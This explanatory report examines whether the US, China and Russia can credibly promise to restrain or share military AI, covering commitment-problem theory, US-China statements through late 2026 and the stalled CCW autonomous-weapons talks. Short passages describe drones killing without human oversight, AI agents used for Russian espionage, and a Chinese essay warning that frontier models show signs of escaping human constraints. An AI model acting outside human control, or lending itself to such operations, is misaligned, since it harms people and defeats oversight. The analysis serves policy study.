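# Whether great powers can be trusted to share or restrain military AI

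## What would great powers be promising, and when can a promise be believed?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. The leading military powers, above all the United States, China and Russia, could promise one another to limit it or to share the benefits of AI. No court or police force can make a great power keep such a promise, so a state that relies on one needs some reason to expect that the other will keep it. Whether a reason is good enough depends on exactly what the other state has promised.

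### Kinds of military AI, and their civilian parts

Much military AI is used for work other than firing weapons, such as logistics. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to link supply records back to procurement so that planners can see what a war of 90 or 180 days would need. Intelligence analysis and targeting are closer to the fighting. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, merges streams of intelligence for American commanders and speeds up the search for targets. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and Stanley credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. At that rate, about 340 targets a day, any promise to keep humans in charge has to account for how much time a person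 can give each target.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's V2U drone is a likely example. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes from this and from the drones' behaviour in battle that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous system. More often, AI does only part of the job. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes semi-autonomous drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine, with software that recognises targets, navigates and guides the aircraft in.

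Cyber operations use AI too. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports a finding by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that Russian operators give espionage work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In nuclear command, software might search radar and satellite data for signs of a missile launch. That could give leaders more time to decide, or it could raise a false alarm that they have no time to check.

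Few of these systems need parts that only an army would buy. A model that recognises objects in pictures can sort parcels or find tanks, and the same chip can run either program. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian drones. More than half of them, including 57 percent of the processors, came from companies based in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics that reached Russia despite sanctions. For software, Russian developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download. They use Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

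The American armed forces also buy from the civilian industry. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point to Pentagon awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that a rival may see a company's product as a military capability. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. The overlap has limits, since a senior official told Harper's conference audience that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre and wants government-owned ones. But a rival watching a new data centre go up cannot tell from the outside whether the chips will do civilian or military work.

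### Four different promises

Diplomats and commentators often use "restraint" and "sharing" to cover at least four different promises without distinguishing them. A state could keep any one of these promises while breaking the rest.

A state can promise to limit how it *uses* AI, most often by keeping humans in control. Governments define human control differently, but they generally agree that a person must decide on a use of force or be able to prevent it effectively. Brookings (2024), a Washington research institute, published a stricter definition in a glossary by American experts in an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to be properly trained on a weapon whose designers tested it. Hardly any of this is visible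 from outside, since a weapon can look the same whether its operator is attentive or bored.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who believe that no human was in the loop. But according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station, and the AI picked its own target only in the last stretch of the flight. Governments could therefore disagree about whether such a strike would breach a promise to keep weapons under human control.

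A starker but unconfirmed case comes from Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" around mid-2024, and that after the switch to this mode the drones killed Russian soldiers without any human oversight. If the report is accurate, changing a setting would be enough to break a promise of human control, and outsiders did not learn of the test until June 2026, about two years later.

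A promise to limit *development* applies at an earlier stage. A state might agree not to build a class of weapon, or not to train AI models above a certain capability. It would break that promise by running a secret project, such as training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. In arms control, a breach meant to gain an advantage before others can respond is called a breakout. Because civilian and military AI share so many parts, a limit on development can deprive a country of medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. Under a limit on use, a state gives up much less, but it keeps the capability it has promised not to use.

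Sharing *economic benefits* means giving other countries part of the gains from AI, such as money, cheap services, or perhaps drugs that AI helped to discover. A great power could break this promise by stopping the payments or raising the price. The recipients would notice within months, so this promise is easier to monitor than one about targeting software, but detecting a breach would not recover the lost money.

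Sharing the *capability* itself, or control of it, gives away more. It could mean sharing chips, a copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), or a vote on what the most powerful systems may do. The giver could cheat by keeping the best version at home, cutting off access in a crisis, or overriding the vote. The receiver could cheat by using a model it got for hospitals to design weapons. Whether the giver can take the capability back depends on how it was shared. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded, such as a copy of Llama in a Russian drone workshop.

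### The commitment problem

Such promises sometimes fail because governments lie or misread each other. But political scientists have also described a way for a promise to fail between governments that are honest, rational and fully informed.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fight when war destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off. He gave two main answers. The first is hidden information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. Both sides can see a deal they would like, but it fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can make that side keep its word.

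Fearon's example is Europe before 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans once it was strong, but Fearon judges such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pushed further because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not think it was the only cause.

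Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several such cases share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. For example, suppose that states A and B divide something worth 100 a year, and that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting would bring each an average of 40 a year, half of the remaining 80. Both would do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each.

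Now suppose A's technology improves, so that from next year A would win nine times in ten. Fighting would then be worth 72 a year to A. A may sincerely offer to keep to 50, but next year it will have no reason to accept less than 72, so B can expect 28 at most. The most A can offer as compensation is the whole 100 this year, which is 60 more than B would get by fighting now. But in every later year B would get 12 less than if it had fought now, and after five such years the extra 60 is gone. A patient B therefore attacks at once, even though both sides know all the figures and both would have preferred the even split.

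If A's chance of winning rises only to seven in ten, A can claim 56 and B keeps 44. That beats 40, and peace holds. Powell's condition for very patient states is that the deal fails when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the first case 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. In the second, 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.16, which is less.

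Nobody can fill in these numbers for AI, but the argument does not require a war. In Powell's general version, "fighting" means any wasteful step a party takes to secure its share while it still can, and he also applies the argument to coups and civil wars. A state that expects to fall behind in AI might drop an agreed limit and race, or sabotage a rival's data centres, for the same reason that B attacks.

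The model also applies to sharing, because some concessions are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more. Fearon counts the war that followed as a possible commitment failure. Chips and frontier models could be concessions of this kind. But Powell recounts a later result of Fearon's, that when each concession shifts power only slightly, rational states keep bargaining and never fight. In Powell's version of that model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, states fight only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. So it matters a good deal whether AI changes the balance of power in small steps or in one leap. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough for one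 state to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

Certainty makes the problem harder, but real governments have little of it. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to threaten their survival. Given these doubts, a promise only has to keep a rival's fear below the level at which the rival would risk acting first.

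### What trust can rest on

Fearon wrote that "Lack of trust arises here from the situation," which suggests that trust between rivals could sensibly mean reliance that has good grounds. Engineers use the word in much the same way. The Brookings glossary quotes a definition by which a computer system is trustworthy if its users can justifiably rely on it. Belief in a government's good character is a poor substitute for such grounds, partly because the government may change. New leaders arrive, and the old ones may want different things once they have more power, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A sound reason for relying on a promise should still hold if a worse leader takes over.

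There are four such grounds. The simplest is the promising state's *own interest*. No ruler wants a machine to launch nuclear missiles against orders, so a promise to prevent that commits a ruler to little beyond what they would do anyway. Self-interest is a weaker ground for believing a promise about drones. Bondar finds that jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses have pushed Russia towards weapons that need no link to an operator, and any army under the same pressures would be tempted to do the same. A state's interest can also depend on what the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint but wants to race if it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does.

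*Verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, helps when the problem is hidden information. The V2U's missing radio parts gave analysts physical evidence, while a software mode may leave none. But checking alone does not solve the commitment problem. In the example, A and B had perfect information, and B still attacked. Verification is most useful when it reveals a breach early enough for someone to respond.

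The *ability of others to respond* is therefore a separate ground for believing a promise. A state may keep its promise because it expects that a breach would lose it trade, chips or allies, or set off an arms build-up against it. Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows when this fails. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The usual remedy is to cooperate for as long as the other does and punish any betrayal, but a gunslinger can't punish a betrayal that kills him. The threat of retaliation can support a promise about drones if the victim of a breach would still have an army afterwards. It gives much less support against a breakout that would leave the victim unable to respond.

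The last ground for believing a promise is a *limit that the state cannot easily undo*. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to threaten its rivals' survival. Fearon had earlier noticed that a rising state can similarly have reason to give away part of its new strength, since this may spare it an attack. He saw an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too. Such limits are hard to find for military AI. An army can remove a human from the decision by changing software and put the human back before an inspector arrives. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it gives the capability to everyone who can run the model, including people neither rival would have chosen.

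## What have the United States and China promised each other about military AI?

By early December 2026 the presidents of the United States and China had jointly affirmed one limit on military AI. It dates from November 2024 and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second limit would cover all "major" military operations, but the only source for it is one American official. Most of the two countries' other commitments are agreements to talk.

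### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

Part of the trouble may have been who attended. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), says that the meeting was about military uses of AI, but that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the American team as generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff.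 On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department.

The delegations also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as another way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. A government with Beijing's aim achieves much of it just by holding the meeting.

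In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This red line covers only the final decision, so software could still read the radar data, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a launch. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and concludes that the two sides need to find red lines that both can accept.

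The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society. In mid-2026 the Lima sentence was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

### Agreements to talk, 2026

When the governments started talking again, their immediate worry was hacking by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander trace this shift to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. After Donald Trump visited Beijing the next month, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors.

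China described the outcome more broadly. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers, and confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society wrote about the summit. China had announced a dialogue with no stated limits, and a US official had talked about a protocol against terrorists and criminals, but neither country had promised to restrain its own military.

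Beijing was slow to say what it wanted from the talks. In early September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had published no clear agenda or objectives, which left Americans to propose most of the topics. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, so the criticism comes from within a Chinese university. Xiao also found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

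That gap ended in September, during trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

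Xi made a state visit to Washington that same week, and afterwards each government published a few sentences on AI. The American sentences appear in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both passages, which compare as follows.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
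| Status | already established | agreed on, to be established |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a communication channel for "SI incidents" | a communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | absent from the passage | absent from the passage, present in a separate readout |

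Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration calls the whole technology "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for AI far beyond human ability. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two presidents also agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text published the next day uses "AI" throughout. The choice of word matters little, but the episode shows why one government's report of an agreement shouldn't be taken as proof that the other will give the same account.

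The last row of the table matters more. China's separate readout of the leaders' meeting, quoted by Lonergan, includes the line that "AI must be kept under human control" and a call to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI." The American passage contains no equivalent. The leaders' public remarks also differed. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep its development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

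The September texts promised another exchange by a set date, which should have been easy to check. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays remarks from early November in which Bessent described the dialogue as established and the incident channel as something the two countries were still setting up. There seems to be no public record that the November exchange took place. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, which could count on a generous reading, but neither government appears to have treated that conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

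### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The three public accounts of what they agreed about AI do not match.

Trump's own account is the vaguest. He told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he publicly opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

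Bessent gave his account a day later in a CNBC interview, and it is the only one of the three that mentions armed forces. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). He listed this among the main achievements of the trip.

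Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website, gives China's account. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it attributes the line about human control only to Xi. It does not mention military operations. A Russian-language version, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), appeared later that evening with more of Trump's remarks and the same line about AI.

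Xi's sentence was not new either. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he had urged all countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", words Xiao presents alongside calls for laws, monitoring and emergency response. In that context, the phrase seems to mean that humanity should keep control of a powerful technology, not necessarily that a soldier must approve each shot. An army could use drones that pick their own targets and still claim that the drones were under human control, because they did what their commanders intended.

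Xi may have privately accepted a specific limit on military operations that China chose not to publish. Or he may have repeated his usual line, and the Americans reported it in more military terms. China's published account fits both possibilities. The two governments can agree on wording when they want to. An earlier White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), from May, includes the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen has nearly the same phrase, but there is no similar shared wording on AI.

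The difference matters a great deal to a general deciding how far to rely on China. If Beijing later let software start an attack, it could truthfully say that it had never published a promise not to. Washington could say the same if Bessent turned out to have been speaking carelessly, since a treasury secretary's television interview is not an order to the Pentagon. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A matching sentence from both governments there would settle whether they had made the promise, though not how it would work.

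### What the words would require

Even if Bessent reported the agreement correctly, it is hard to say what the two presidents agreed to, because he described it in three ways in one interview. His broadest version referred to "any military decisions". He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

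A commander who orders an air campaign and lets software choose the targets would break the first version but not the third, because a person launched the operation. The American campaign against Iran would also satisfy the third version, however briefly anyone looked at each target, because people decided to start it. Few governments have ever planned to let a machine start a war by itself, so if the third version is the real one, it requires almost nothing that the two armed forces would not do anyway.

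"Major" is also unclear. One autonomous boat firing on one patrol ship is not a major operation, though it might start one. It isn't clear whether the word covers a cyberattack by AI agents on a power grid, which could do more harm than an air raid. "Involved" is even weaker. A sleepy officer who presses "confirm" is involved, but would fail the stricter test of human control in the Brookings glossary.

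The Lima statement is stronger on this point because everyone can recognise the use of a nuclear weapon, and "control over the decision" means more than having a person present. It is also public and attributed to both leaders. But it does not define control, and an officer with four minutes to decide and a system reporting high confidence might exercise very little of it.

All of these statements are between the United States and China alone. Russia is not party to any of them, although after Shenzhen Trump spoke of a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Neither country has ratified any of them as a treaty, so a later president would be free to drop them.

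The September arrangements are easier to interpret but restrain less. Lonergan notes that they have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's work on AI or shift the balance between them. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding) rather than arms control.

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. Xiao explains that in a tense moment, a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and the other government might have little time to find out what happened. A quick message could help, but the published texts set up the channel without requiring anyone to use it, and they do not define an incident. A government that attacked on purpose would also want to call it an accident, so the message helps only if the sender can add something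 that a liar could not, such as technical records or a visible halt to the operation.

Officials also have to understand an incident before they can report it. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with authority. The US government's testing expertise is mainly in a small Commerce Department centre that has no power over whether a company releases a model. The Treasury, which has traditionally had little to do with AI, leads the talks. China has no agency with clear power to judge the risks of frontier models. Xiao identifies the same problem and would start with a small step, naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

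### Is a promise worth anything if both sides would have kept it anyway?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima statement was not a bargain, because each government already thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. "What was negotiated was the timing and context of the announcement," they write, not whether either government would follow the policy.

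MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the new dialogue produce understandings of the same sort, with each side describing its methods for reducing risk and neither making concessions in return for the other's restraint. Others want more. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, hopes for agreements that would put some limits on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters including "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much of the next phase, and that the governments would have to rebuild a minimum of trust before they could define red lines.

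If they are right, the Lima promise rests on self-interest alone, because neither side could respond to a breach in kind. When one side breaks a limit on missiles, the other can build more missiles. But if China let a machine make its nuclear launch decisions, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same and could not credibly threaten to. It would have to punish the breach in another area, such as trade, and it might not detect the breach at all.

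The reply is that a public statement still sets a standard. Allies, rivals and a government's own officers can cite it, and a later leader who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would have to abandon it openly or break it in secret. Lonergan thinks China echoed the Lima wording in September 2026 when it said that AI must stay under human control. That would suggest the language has spread from nuclear weapons to AI in general, though it has become vaguer. The Lima statement is also still cited, whereas the meetings that came before it stopped. However, there seems to be no public example of either side changing a weapons programme because of the statement, which would be better evidence that it matters.

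On balance, the reply works for the Lima statement on nuclear use but not yet for the Shenzhen understanding. A standard needs a text that both sides accept, and people must be able to see when someone violates it. Both sides accept the Lima text, and a violation would be visible, at least in principle. The Shenzhen understanding so far meets neither condition.

When a promise depends on self-interest, it matters what each government fears. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten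 human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay is easy to publish, and this one may serve China's diplomacy as well as express a fear. Still, the Party uses *Qiushi* to instruct its own members, so the essay is better evidence of official thinking than a statement to foreign guests at a summit. It supports the belief that Beijing really does not want machines to escape human control. A rival can learn much less from it about whether China would keep a person in charge of a drone that works exactly as designed. Lonergan adds that Beijing thinks about AI risk partly in terms of the security of the regime and the Party, so the human control it has in mind may well be control by the Party.

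American concern is harder to judge. Bessent told CNBC that rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding on military use, but in the same interview he said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his administration announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. These positions are consistent with a promise to keep a human involved in launching a major operation, but a leader who expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason to interpret "major" and "involved" as narrowly as possible.

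## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and by November 2026 nearly 100 supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. No treaty has resulted, partly because any member of the Geneva forum can block a decision. The larger obstacle is that several states that build these weapons, above all Russia and the United States, do not want binding rules. The other governments could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the armies they most want to restrain.

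### How the CCW works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add a protocol to the convention for each kind of weapon they want to ban or restrict. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists five so far, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a treaty want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

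Members decide by consensus, so one member can block a text that the other 127 accept, and it doesn't need a good reason. It can also object to the agenda, a single word in a report or who may speak, which uses up time for everything else. But the rule makes great powers willing to join the forum, because no majority can impose law on them, and it ensures that any protocol that passes has the consent of the states with the largest arsenals.

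Members held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. In 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group was to draft possible parts of a document without deciding whether the document would be a treaty.

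The group produced a draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which its members kept revising. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" for such weapons, according to ThePrint. Under a caveat at the top, no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

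On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, welcomed it as an important step. But states could agree on the words while disagreeing about their meaning. In a United Nations transcript of the closing statements, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control of a weapon.

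### The Seventh Review Conference

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and could decide to start negotiating a protocol. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the coalition counted 98 halfway through the conference. That count includes states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so it is looser than a list of signatures.

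Supporters considered two timetables. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising reporting by *The Guardian*, describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a slower version with a 2028 deadline, while only a dozen states supported finishing within one year.

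Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over the rights of observers. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines. Løvold tracked the majority's proposal as it lost its legal force over successive drafts.

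| When | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | the majority's proposal |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | all the operative parts in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | further rules only "where appropriate" |
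| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | no commitment to a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | legal force left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | no "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but more neutral accounts report the same result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also says the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Jurist's account of the draft final document adds that the expert group will write the text in 2027 and 2028, and that members put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is done.

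*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the outcome a significant step forward. The ministry has some grounds for this view, because the old mandate only let the experts formulate "elements of an instrument" for three years, and now they are to write the instrument itself. But members must still agree by consensus on its content, and then on whether to make it law, so a state that dislikes the result has at least two more chances to stop it.

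Russia did most of the visible blocking. Løvold reports that it rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, and that the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

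The United States might not have accepted a binding mandate even if Russia had given way. Under a consensus rule, when one member is certain to object, others who share its view don't need to object themselves. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel had come to Geneva opposed to binding rules. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control, but they were still reluctant to put any such rule in a treaty.

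### What the powers say they want

The United States prefers voluntary norms and would leave each state to control its own weapons under the existing laws of war. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it also argued that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. Israel has made a similar argument.

Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. At the Review Conference, it cited one of its earlier papers, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. It also wants the subject to stay within the CCW, where decisions require consensus and Russia can therefore block any treaty.

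*India* has called a binding treaty premature. It too wants the discussion to stay in the CCW.

The *United Kingdom* also argues that existing law is enough, and it did not back the Irish-led call for negotiations. *France*, Germany and 48 other states did back it. For several years France has favoured banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Yet Bot Mutiny's summary of the conference lists France and Germany, like Britain, among the countries that resisted a binding law and advocated a non-binding agreement. This may be because France wanted a protocol but would settle for less to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. Løvold says the pro-treaty majority as a whole made similar concessions on the last night.

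Votes in the UN General Assembly also show these positions, because no state has a veto there. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States, Britain and France voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. The resolution was easy to support because it expressed concern and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views.

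The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution went further, calling on CCW members to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had voted yes in 2023, voted no, as did Russia. Both the American government and the request had changed since 2023, so the two votes don't establish why the United States switched. But the switch does show that a yes vote in 2023 was weak evidence of a state's willingness to accept a treaty.

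### What China would ban

China sounds more favourable to a treaty than the other two leading powers. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it was among the states at the Review Conference that said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

How much China would give up depends on what it means by an autonomous weapon. In a working paper for the CCW talks in 2018, it gave five basic characteristics:

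1. The weapon is lethal.
2. It operates with no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It has indiscriminate effects, killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It can evolve, learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must meet all five conditions, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that kills at random and that they cannot switch off. The fourth condition limits the ban to indiscriminate weapons, which the laws of war already forbid.

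Russia's V2U drone, which seems to pick its own targets without a radio link, shows how far apart the definitions are. It fits the expert group's description, because it can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Under China's definition, Russia could reply that a person chose the area and launched the drone, that the software looks for military targets, and that it learns nothing during the flight. Any one of these answers, if true, would exempt the V2U from the ban, as it would a Chinese equivalent.

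In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which must stay under human control and can be suspended at any time. The proposal resembles the French approach in form, and a strict rule for the acceptable group could restrain armies a good deal. But the banned group still had much the same characteristics as before.

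China may regard the narrow definition as an opening position that it would relax in a real negotiation. Or it may be using the definition to support a popular cause without restricting its own forces. Negotiators could find out which by asking whether China would accept the expert group's wording as the scope of a binding protocol. Because of the Russian and American objections, China has not yet had to answer.

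### The case against a treaty

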